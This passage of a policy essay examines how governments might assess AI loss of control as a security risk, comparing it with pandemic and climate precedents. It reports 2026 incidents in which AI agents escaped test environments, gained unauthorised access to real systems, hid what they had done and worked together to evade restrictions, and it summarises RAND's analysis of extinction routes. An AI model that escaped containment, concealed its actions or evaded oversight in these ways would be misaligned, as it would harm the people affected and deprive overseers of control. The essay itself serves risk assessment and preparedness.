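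Punishment is another difference between models and human insiders. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, refused to give up control of part of the city's network and handed over the passwords only after the police had jailed him. Nobody can jail a model that locks out its administrators, but a department can suspend a model without a hearing, repeat the same test thousands of times and read everything it writes without invading anyone's privacy.

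A model also comes from an outside company, which can make it slow to remove. Anthropic wanted contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using them for all lawful purposes, and designated the company a supply chain risk. By 1 May the administration was trying to ban Anthropic's models from government work. On 10 September Michael said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

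Officials can suspend an employee's access in a day. The Pentagon might have moved faster in an emergency than it did in its dispute with Anthropic, which was about contract terms rather than misbehaviour. Still, Vincent reports that Anthropic's technology was deeply embedded in the systems of the military and its other suppliers. The power to withdraw a model's access is of little use if work stops without the model, so a department would need a tested replacement before an emergency.

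The supplier can also update a model after testers approve it, and the new version may behave differently, whereas an employee remains the same person after a security review. If testing takes months and companies release new models every few months, officials must either use older models or shorten the tests.

### Systems outside the programme

The insider-risk approach has its largest gap at the AI developers, because a model becomes a government insider only when a department or contractor gives it access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at OpenAI, so a programme for models on government networks would not have covered them. The government dealt with such systems separately. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers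 criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

Developers could apply Nadella's principles to their own unreleased models. This would be valuable because a dangerous new ability may appear during development, months before any government office uses the model. Neither his essay nor the Apollo memorandum would require them to do so.

Freely downloadable models are another gap. Nadella includes them, and the Pentagon's agreements cover some. A department can thoroughly test and contain its own copy, and the developer cannot change that copy remotely. But anyone else can run the same model without safeguards, and the department cannot stop them by withdrawing access. The same is true of copies of an agent that have escaped from a government network.

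The approach also does little about passive loss of control. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Each use is authorised, so monitoring for harmful actions would detect nothing wrong, even if the office gradually lost the ability to do the work itself.

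## How likely it is, and whether analysts can say

The four views on classifying loss of control depend to different degrees on how likely it is. A department can restrict the AI on its own networks without an estimate, because the restrictions also guard against ordinary mistakes. A British risk register entry needs a likelihood score, and an intelligence agency has to decide whether the danger deserves its analysts' time. Critics who would leave it out usually assume the chance is tiny or nobody can estimate it. Published estimates differ enormously, partly because they cover different events and periods.

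### A survey of security practitioners

The most direct evidence of what American security officials believe is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute sent 350 invitations and 111 people completed the survey. Of these, 87 per cent were current or former US government staff, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47 per cent had worked in the Defense Department and 21 per cent in an intelligence agency.

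In one question, respondents estimated what the report calls "the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years". The median answer was 33 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent. Answers clustered towards the two ends of the range, so the median reflects a midpoint between two groups more than a shared opinion.

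The respondents were nevertheless more worried about people using AI to do harm than about losing control of it. Asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI, which is close to passive loss of control, each got 39 per cent. This is compatible with the 33 per cent figure, since a respondent can think loss of control fairly likely but expect misuse to come sooner or do more damage. The rankings support Klippenstein's claim that security professionals worry most about familiar dangers, but not the suggestion that they see no other dangers.

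The sample is a serious limitation. The institute recruited people through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in it, has published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

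The survey cannot establish what the wider security community thinks, because 239 of the 350 people invited did not respond. If all 111 respondents answered this question, about 56 of them gave 33 per cent or more. The share of all those invited who hold that view could then be anywhere from roughly 16 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would have given such a high figure, to 84 per cent, if all of them would have. The true share is probably well inside those limits.

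Experience in government is also different from skill at forecasting. Another part of the survey asked for early, central and late estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability. Seventeen people gave years out of order, and two more gave them exactly backwards. About one in six respondents therefore had trouble expressing uncertainty in numbers, or misread the question.

### What the 33 per cent refers to

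"Operating outside human control" could mean an agent that escapes for an afternoon or one that nobody can ever stop. Other answers suggest that many respondents expect most losses of control to fall well short of catastrophe. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance at 1 to under 5 per cent, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. These answers support a risk register entry on a limited emergency more than one on human extinction.

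Different readings of the question may also explain some of the clustering. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, six days after the survey closed. After that, anyone who counted a brief escape as loss of control would have had to answer 100 per cent, because one had already happened. Someone using the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition could still have answered 5 per cent. A repeat survey would be more informative if respondents estimated the likelihood of two or three specific events separately.

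The foreword to the survey report claims that a majority of respondents already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This is true only of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. About 34 of them (61 per cent) put the risk that high, and they make up less than a third of the full sample. About a quarter of those asked said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

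### RAND's extinction study

RAND researchers studied the worst case, human extinction, without estimating its probability. For their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, they started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

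They examined three methods. Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient, because even the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third was to manufacture greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the planet uninhabitable.

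According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND researchers found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war but could not rule out one through disease. They called the gases a "true extinction threat" but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in producing them.

In every scenario, the AI would need to aim to cause human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If that is right, the cloud-service agent from the earlier example could cause a national emergency but would not wipe out humanity as a side effect of staying online.

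The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, disputes this in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that the decisive event is the loss of control, because an AI that ruled over people could kill them with simple methods, as past genocides show, and take as long as it liked. This is a fair criticism of an analysis that concentrates on how an AI could overcome a functioning society. But the perpetrators of those genocides did not depend on their victims to keep the power stations running. The Observatory's argument therefore still depends on an AI that can do without human maintainers, which is one of RAND's four requirements.

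RAND's extinction study is not evidence that loss of control itself is unlikely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by other RAND researchers, calls loss-of-control risks "increasingly plausible" and says that they remain unaddressed. Both reports can be right, because an AI could escape human control and do great damage without threatening human survival.

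### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report still described models' attempts to undermine human control as rudimentary. Disclosures that summer gave analysts their first substantial evidence from outside the laboratory. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Wired reported in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment.

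The cases differ in ways that affect what analysts can conclude from them. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, whereas Anthropic's models already had access to the internet. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they had done. Testers at both companies had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do.

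Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who proposed the six-step warning scale in February, declined to say what level applied at the time. On their criteria, Anthropic's incidents alone would probably justify level 2, which covers isolated cases that affect real systems. The Hugging Face break-in scores higher because the agents obtained access nobody had given them, concealed what they were doing, and worked together to get around restrictions, which matches three of the seven indicators. Under a literal reading of the criteria, that is enough for level 4, "severe". But people stopped the agents, and under Verma's reversibility test, anything people can still undo falls below that level.

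Level 3, "high", is the fairest rating for the year as a whole. Similar incidents occurred at more than one developer, and several indicators appeared together in one incident. An official could argue for a lower level because all the incidents began in tests. The scale has no rule for tests that end up affecting the real world.

The incidents show that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real systems without a person directing each step, and that capable companies can misjudge the limits of their own test environments. They do not show that agents can survive a determined effort to remove them, or that they would behave this way with their usual safeguards in place. Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the disclosures still disagreed. Some thought a catastrophe was likely if companies failed to adopt adequate safeguards, while others called the scenario vague and far-fetched.

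It is also hard to estimate frequency from the disclosures, because the public does not know how many evaluations passed without trouble. The total is known for one test. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. That rate applies to a single kind of test, and an office assistant that schedules meetings has far fewer opportunities to do harm.

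Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, the number of known cases is a minimum, and better monitoring would make the problem appear to grow.

### The words American analysts use

Even with better evidence, American analysts would have to express their judgment using one of two matching sets of likelihood terms, as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (*ICD 203*) requires. ODNI dates the directive's standards to 2007 and their revision to January 2015.

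| Chance | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Agencies have good reason to fix the meanings of probability words. An early survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, described in the CIA article *Def of Estimative Expressions*, found reasonable agreement about "likely" and "probable" but none about "possible" or many verb forms. Recent official statements on AI are also ambiguous. McCallum spoke of systems that "may" evade control and Gabbard of machines that "may" threaten American interests, and a listener could take either to mean 1 per cent or 40. The term "non-zero" excludes almost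 no probability. AI researchers used it in September 2026, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), when they publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade.

However, the directive's vocabulary is poorly suited to rare disasters. It has one category for everything from 1 to 5 per cent and none for anything lower, whereas the British register divides the range below 5 per cent into three bands. "Almost no chance" also sounds dismissive. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4 per cent chance of crashing, but an analyst following the directive would have to call that chance "remote".

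Percentages would avoid this problem, and American agencies have tried them. The CIA article *ICs Struggle to Express* describes an experiment the Defense Intelligence Agency began in January 1976, in which analysts added percentages to two of its main report series. The argument about wording continues, and The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* calls for a new version of the scale.

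Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. Someone who has tested a coin can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads, while someone who knows nothing about two wrestlers might also give each an even chance of winning, but with low confidence. Agencies have often blurred the difference. A paper from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded to that failure and to the attacks of September 2001 by requiring evaluators to check whether analysts express uncertainty properly.

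Analysts can make a judgment about loss of control even when their confidence is low. Under the directive, they should explain the causes of their uncertainty, such as gaps in information or reliance on assumptions, and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would raise or lower it.

### How the period changes the answer

The survey question covered ten years, the British register covers the next five for accidents, and the American threat assessment is mainly about the next year or so. To compare them, an analyst has to convert the survey's figure to the shorter periods. The simplest way is to assume the chance is the same every year until the event happens.

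If the chance of a loss of control over ten years is 33 per cent, the chance of none in that time is 67 per cent. With a constant yearly chance p, (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.67, so p is about 0.039, or 4 per cent. The chance over five years is 1 − 0.67^(5/10), or about 18 per cent. Dividing 33 by two and by ten would give 16.5 and 3.3 per cent. Both are slightly too low because division ignores the possibility of more than one event.

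Assuming a constant chance is convenient but probably wrong. The median respondent expected AI with human-level abilities in 2032, and people who expect more capable systems to be more dangerous would put most of the risk in the later years. The table therefore includes a second case, in which the underlying rate rises by half each year but the total chance over ten years is still 33 per cent. The British scores come from applying the register's likelihood bands to each figure, although officials use only the two-year and five-year periods.

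| Period | Constant rate | American term | British score | Rising rate | American term | British score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33% | Unlikely | 5 | 33% | Unlikely | 5 |
| 5 years | 18% | Very unlikely | 4 | 4.6% | Almost no chance | 3 |
| 2 years | 7.7% | Very unlikely | 4 | 0.9% | Below the scale | 2 |
| 1 year | 3.9% | Almost no chance | 3 | 0.4% | Below the scale | 2 |

The same belief can therefore produce the highest British score or one of the lowest, depending on the period assessed. An American analyst with that belief could honestly call the event "unlikely" or say there was "almost no chance" of it. The period matters even more if the danger is growing. In the rising case, a British department would give loss of control a score of 3 over five years but 2 over two years.

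Disagreement is also harder to see over shorter periods. At a constant rate, the middle half of the survey's answers, 15 to 75 per cent over ten years, becomes about 8 to 50 per cent over five years and 2 to 13 per cent over one. People who disagree strongly about the next decade could therefore all accept that a loss of control in the next year is "very unlikely" or less likely still. The 2026 threat assessment's silence is compatible with its drafters sharing the median respondent's view.

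### What analysts could write

An American analyst who accepted the constant-rate figure could write that there is almost no chance of a serious loss of control in the coming year, and that the chance over ten years is higher but still less than even. In a separate sentence, the analyst would state low confidence and explain that the judgment rests on a few incidents, most of them in tests. The analyst would also have to define "serious", because the survey's phrase is too vague to use.

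Readers could then check the estimate against reported incidents. Suppose ten AI agents a year break into real systems without permission. A 4 per cent yearly chance of serious loss of control implies that people would be unable to contain about one in 250 such incidents. With 100 incidents a year, it implies one in 2,500. Engineers and incident responders can debate these rates more usefully than a bare 33 per cent, because they can examine how close each incident came to getting out of control.

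Analysts could also record whether agents meet RAND's requirements, such as keeping themselves running without human help or persuading someone to assist them. If several agents a year began to do either, analysts would have grounds to raise the one-in-250 figure. They would have reason to lower it after a year with many break-ins if responders found most of them and ended each one they found within hours.

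## What happened when pandemics were added to threat assessments

Infectious disease is a useful precedent for AI because governments added it to their threat assessments even though it is not usually caused by an enemy. American intelligence agencies completed a formal estimate on the subject in January 2000. British officials treated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005. Both governments were still badly prepared when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020.

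### How disease became an American security matter

The National Intelligence Council's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (2000) is the public version of that estimate. In the preface, John Gannon, the council's chairman, wrote that it responded to growing concern among senior leaders, but he did not name any one official who asked for it. He described it as part of a wider effort that included President Clinton's 1996 directive calling for a more focused policy on infectious disease. An officer from the armed forces' medical intelligence centre and a council analyst drafted the text, and epidemiologists from inside and outside government reviewed it.

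The drafters had to explain why intelligence agencies should care about microbes. David Gordon, who directed the work, summarised their reasons at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2000:

- Hostile states or terrorists could use disease as a weapon.
- Travellers and immigrants could bring in infections that kill Americans.
- Disease could weaken American troops abroad and the foreign armies that supply peacekeepers.
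- AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria could hold back economies and undermine societies in countries that mattered to the United States.
- Trade embargoes, travel restrictions and arguments over drug patents could cause friction between governments.

Of these reasons, only biological attack involves an enemy. The others connect disease to things that security officials already followed, such as armies, alliances and unstable governments. In the worst-hit African countries, for example, the drafters expected AIDS to kill many officers, teachers and civil servants and to leave a generation of orphans. They thought this would intensify struggles for power and that some of the resulting conflicts might draw in the United States. The argument was based on how disease affects a country, so it did not depend on whether a virus could have intent.

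The estimate soon had some effect. In April 2000, *AIDS Is Declared Threat to Security* (Gellman, 2000) reported that the Clinton administration had formally designated AIDS a threat to national security and doubled its budget request for fighting the disease overseas, to $254 million. Gellman wrote that intelligence reports had spurred the effort, but some officials also credited activists who had disrupted Vice President Gore's campaign events. Gore's national security adviser called the money inadequate. The United Nations thought Africa alone needed nearly $2 billion for prevention and about as much again for treatment. The designation itself brought no extra funding, according to *AIDS Deemed National Security Threat* (CBS News, 2000).

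The drafters had also considered something like COVID-19. They cited the US Institute of Medicine's view that the next major disease threat to the country might be a previously unknown pathogen, and reported that epidemiologists generally agreed another killer influenza pandemic was only a matter of time. But the scenario they judged most likely for the next 20 years assumed that no deadly and highly infectious new disease would appear. At the hearing, Representative Donald Payne asked what contingency plans existed if diseases spread unchecked. Gordon replied that most of the effort went into preventing the worst case and that there was "no grand plan" for dealing with it. He said planning would become more prominent if the country seemed to be moving towards that outcome.

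Later directors of national intelligence repeated the warning in their yearly assessments. The 2013 edition described a new, easily transmissible respiratory disease as one of the most disruptive events possible. In January 2019 the director told Congress that the country and the world "will remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic".

### Two British scenarios

Britain's first public National Risk Register, in August 2008, showed pandemic influenza as the emergency with the greatest potential impact, well above terrorist attacks and coastal flooding. CIDRAP News' *Britain ranks flu pandemic among top threats* (2008) reported that, in the worst case, a pandemic could infect up to half the population and kill as many as 750,000 people. A year later, swine flu caused only 457 officially recorded deaths in Britain. The Cabinet Office kept the pandemic entry at the top of its 2010 register,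 reasoning that one mild outbreak did not make the next one less likely or less severe.

UK officials kept a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases other than influenza. The government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* rated the chance of pandemic influenza at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 and gave it the maximum impact score of 5. Emerging diseases scored only 3 for impact, as inland flooding did, and their estimated chance was lower, from 1 in 200 up to 1 in 20.

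The classified assessments behind the register show how large the gap was. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report from the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, compares the worst-case figures.

| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other emerging disease | Casualties, other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
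| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

COVID-19, an emerging disease other than influenza, had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, over 1,100 times the death toll in the 2019 assessment.

The 2014 entry, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), shows that officials got the low number by applying a fatality rate of up to 10 per cent to 2,000 cases. They took the rate from SARS, the coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. COVID-19 killed about 1 per cent of the 22 million people in Britain with officially recorded infections. It was roughly a tenth as deadly per case as the disease in the scenario but infected 11,000 times as many people, so the officials' mistake was to underestimate how far a new disease could spread.

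### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The number of deaths in the influenza plans was not the main problem. In 2016, officials told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps in as little as 15 weeks, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). COVID-19 deaths fell within that range, though over three years.

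The plans misjudged how people would respond to the disease. In the influenza scenario, officials assumed that the illness would spread through the population, and they planned to cope with the sick and the dead. For other diseases, they assumed that contact tracing would stop the outbreak while it was small. They had no scenario for a large outbreak that the government would try to suppress, so they did not work out what mass testing, quarantine or lockdowns would require. In the 2014 entry, they assumed 100 contacts to follow up for every confirmed case. At that rate, 2,000 cases would mean 200,000 contacts, which is difficult but possible, while a million cases would mean 100 million, more than the country's population.

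In 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens judged another outbreak of an emerging respiratory disease likely, but said it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still based its scenario on SARS alone. According to another government paper, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), sustained spread of a new airborne disease between people was possible, but the paper's scenario involved only short-term, localised disruption to routine healthcare. Once officials had put a precise figure in the entry, planners could easily overlook how little evidence supported it.

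Officials had reasons for their approach. The Cabinet Office explained in its 2023 register that planners had expected an influenza plan to overlap considerably with plans for other respiratory diseases. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses also thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on the scale of COVID-19. But Hallett rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen such a disease. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that new coronaviruses could be deadly, and one of the two experts called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

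### A response with no owner

The health department was officially the lead department for the pandemic, but it had no authority over much of the response. It needed the Home Office to introduce health checks at the border and the Treasury to support people who could not work. These departments had reasonable objections, which only the centre of government could settle. When the pandemic came, the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office took charge of the response, although they had not led the preparations for it.

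Responsibility was also unclear within the health department's field. Emma Reed, an official whose job covered pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. A committee of ministers that was supposed to oversee such risks had been abolished before the pandemic. From 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett's team asked the government for the plan, it received only interim plans written by two health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

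Because of this division of work, the assessments also lacked a full analysis of the risks of response measures such as lockdown. Officials on a new pandemic board discovered this after the lockdown of March 2020, which contributed to a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April. A health department would not normally estimate that kind of damage, and the Treasury was not responsible for the pandemic scenario.

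Hallett recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of government and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. A 2022 government review had found a similar weakness. When a new kind of crisis did not fit one department, departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for it and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give that responsibility up.

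### Warnings too general to act on

American leaders had plenty of long-range warnings of a pandemic. In October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held an exercise about a new coronavirus. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, Dahl (2020), a scholar of intelligence failures, compares these warnings with the repeated warnings about terrorism that officials and commissions gave before the attacks of September 2001. He argues that such warnings rarely lead to action unless leaders also have specific intelligence and are willing to listen to it.

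In testimony in 2019, the director of national intelligence warned of a pandemic, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. A president who accepted all of these warnings would still not have known what to do first. A more useful warning might have named an event, such as sustained spread between people in three countries, and the step that should follow, such as ordering tests for every large hospital.

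Specific intelligence came late, and most of it had to come from doctors and laboratories. Chinese officials blocked reports during the first weeks. The virus was probably spreading in the United States by late January or early February 2020, at levels too low for the surveillance systems to detect. PREDICT, an American programme that looked for animal viruses capable of infecting people, had run out of funding in September 2019. An intelligence briefer first told President Trump about the virus on 23 January, and said it did not appear very deadly. In a December 2022 report, Democrats on the House intelligence committee criticised the intelligence agencies for being slow to redirect their secret collection towards the outbreak.

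Better information would not have been enough. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even severe influenza, but Dahl finds that Trump still declined to act decisively. Dahl doesn't blame Trump alone, because many American states and foreign governments were slow too. He developed the argument in a book, and Georgetown University Press's *Erik Dahl* (2023) introduces it with the point that years of predictions had failed to prevent the disaster.

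The earlier warnings did some good. Governments and researchers had strengthened disease surveillance after SARS and Ebola, and Dahl thinks the crisis would have been much worse without it. But Hallett points out that more surveillance also produces more false alarms, and that people who have heard several may ignore a real one.

### Disease in the assessments since COVID-19

In the 2023 register, British officials replaced the pandemic influenza scenario with a pandemic that could take a broader range of forms. They kept a separate entry for smaller outbreaks of emerging disease, and both entries appear in the UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025). In its guide to the 2026 edition, the government listed a "disease X" pandemic, caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people, first among six spotlight risks.

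The UK Health Security Agency now publishes a more detailed assessment of its own, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers major health risks over the next five years and complements the national register. In its response to Hallett's report, the UK government said it had also set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, opened its risk assessments to more outside challenge and designed a national programme of exercises. These changes address some of the failures directly, though Hallett had described the work on multiple scenarios as unfinished.

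The American public assessment has moved in the opposite direction. The 2024 edition still had a section on health security, but the 2025 edition had none, and the March 2026 edition had no heading for disease. The 2026 edition does cover one danger to health at length, reporting that fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025 and discussing the cartels that supply them. COVID-19 killed far more Americans, but a pandemic has no comparable adversary behind it. Loss of control also lacks an obvious adversary, so it could be dropped just as easily.

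### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pandemic planners could draw on a historical record and an established profession, which people assessing AI do not have. British health officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to about 14 per cent, which fits the range in the 2015 register. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI loss of control. Epidemiologists also have long experience of measuring how diseases spread and kill, while researchers have been testing AI agents for only a few years.

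Even with these advantages, specialists made large errors. The 2000 estimate said Asia might overtake Africa in HIV infections by 2010, but Asia's total stayed far lower. Forecasts about AI probably deserve less trust than forecasts about disease. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method in 2021, recommended that officials give less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness. This advice suits AI loss of control, whose likelihood is hard to estimate. But officials still need some evidence that a danger is plausible before they spend money on it, because they could imagine any number of terrible and very unlikely events.

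Past events can also mislead planners. British officials relied on SARS, an outbreak that health workers had contained, and concluded that other new diseases would stay small. The break-in at Hugging Face could mislead AI planners in the same way. People stopped those agents, so planners who relied only on that incident would assume that engineers can always regain control quickly. Officials could add a second scenario in which copies of the agents keep spreading for months. They should also record which figures are guesses, so that nobody later repeats a number like the 200 deaths without its caveat.

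There is more scope to prevent an AI emergency than a pandemic. No government can stop every virus from passing from animals to people, but a developer can delay a model's release. Planning only for the aftermath would therefore be a worse mistake for AI than it was for influenza.

Unclear responsibility could be as much of a problem as it was in 2020, because British work on loss of control is already divided among several bodies. If an escaped AI agent disabled hospitals and banks, ministers might have to choose between disconnecting a data centre to stop the agent and keeping it running for the patients who depend on it. None of those bodies could make that decision for the whole government, but the new Cabinet committee could decide in advance who would make it.

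Loss of control of an AI might be easier to detect early than an outbreak in some respects, because Congress could require American developers to report incidents, a power it did not have over officials in Wuhan. But countries often hesitate to report outbreaks for fear of economic damage and stigma, and AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about a runaway agent. AI also has no equivalent of the worldwide network of clinics and laboratories that looks for new diseases.

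## What happened when climate change was added to threat assessments

Climate change, like disease, has no enemy behind it, but it reached American threat assessments by a different route. Retired officers made the case in public, Congress made it a legal requirement, and intelligence analysts took their facts from scientists. It then appeared in the annual assessments for more than a decade, under presidents of both parties, until the agencies dropped it in 2025.

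### The retired officers' report

In 2006 CNA, an American research organisation working mainly for the armed forces, brought together eleven retired generals and admirals to study how a warmer climate would affect national security. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official for environmental security, directed the study, according to the slides *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (Gaffney, 2007). Scientists, government officials and people from industry briefed the group. The officers looked 30 to 40 years ahead, roughly the time it takes to develop new military capabilities, and published their report in April 2007.

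The officers called climate change a "threat multiplier for instability" in volatile regions. In their account, drought and floods reduce supplies of food and clean water, people move in search of both, and weak governments become weaker. Extremists take advantage, and the United States may have to send troops. The officers said that most conventional threats involve "a single entity acting in specific ways and points in time", while climate change could cause lasting problems in many countries at once.

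If 40 fragile countries each have a 5 per cent chance of civil war in a given year, and drought raises it to 6 per cent, the expected number of new wars rises from 2 a year to 2.4. A general who may have to send troops would care about the difference, but no analyst could show that the climate had caused a particular war. The idea of a threat multiplier therefore avoids the question of intent, but it is hard to test.

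It also let officials who worried about failed states, terrorism and foreign oil keep their priorities. The officers cited President George W. Bush's 2007 State of the Union address, which linked oil dependence to hostile regimes and called climate change a serious challenge.

### An assessment built on public science

Congress took up the subject within weeks. Bartlett, a Republican congressman, reported in his column *Defense Bill Could Mandate a Report on Climate Change* that a House committee had voted 58 to 0 for an annual defence bill requiring an assessment of how climate change would affect military missions. The vote was on the whole bill, so it does not show that all 58 members cared about the climate clause. In the Senate, John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, added climate language to the same act, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says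 Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010).

Thomas Fingar, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, told two House committees in June 2008 that the intelligence agencies' work on climate change followed a 2006 review of intelligence priorities. After seeing draft language from Congress in spring 2007, the council decided to produce a formal National Intelligence Assessment (Fingar, 2008, *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*).

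The agencies do no climate research, so the analysts relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the science. They adopted a mid-range projection from its latest report and did not judge the science themselves. The choice of projection made little difference because they looked only as far as 2030, and projections barely differed over the first 20 to 25 years, even in scenarios with large cuts in emissions. The analysts could therefore treat the future climate as nearly fixed and concentrate on how countries would cope with it.

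They also needed a rule for what counted as a security matter. They asked whether an effect would directly hit the United States, an ally or an economic partner, and whether a humanitarian disaster would use up American resources. They then asked whether the effect would significantly strengthen or weaken the country's geopolitical, military or economic power or its social cohesion. As in the 2000 estimate on disease, the test was based on consequences, not intent.

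They judged that climate change alone was unlikely to make any state fail by 2030, but that it would worsen poverty, social tensions and weak government. They expected it to affect the United States mainly through its effects on other countries, and thought American farms might benefit for a few decades. Fingar also told the committees that some coastal bases faced a significant and growing risk of flood damage, and that frequent relief missions could leave the armed forces less ready for combat.

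Critics at the hearing called the assessment a distraction from terrorism. Republicans also argued that analysts who used only public sources had added nothing new. *Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment* (Weisshaar, 2008) reports that Fingar replied, "Information is information; knowledge is knowledge." Fingar himself partly supported the Republicans' argument when he said that outside researchers could do much of the remaining work without secret sources. But climate scientists would not normally have worked out which governments could cope with a drought or what that meant for American forces.

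The assessment was classified, but both parties wanted it released. Democrats wanted businesses and agencies to be able to prepare, and Republicans thought it contained little. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who chaired one of the panels, said that the words "climate change" and "international security" would be "forever linked".

### From coastal bases to a formal estimate

Many in the Pentagon were reluctant to treat climate change as a security threat. CNAS reported discomfort, particularly in the ground forces, with treating this kind of challenge as one. The National Defense Strategy of June 2008 mentioned climate change only twice. But the new law required the Pentagon to consider it in the Quadrennial Defense Review, then its main strategy document, and the 2010 edition was the first to do so.

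In that review, officials wrote that climate change does not cause conflict alone but "may act as an accelerant of instability or conflict". Rising seas gave them a second reason for concern, which even an officer who doubted the link between drought and civil war could accept. *The Pentagon on Climate Change*, from Earth: The Operators' Manual, describes a draft that counted more than 30 American bases already at elevated risk from sea level rise.

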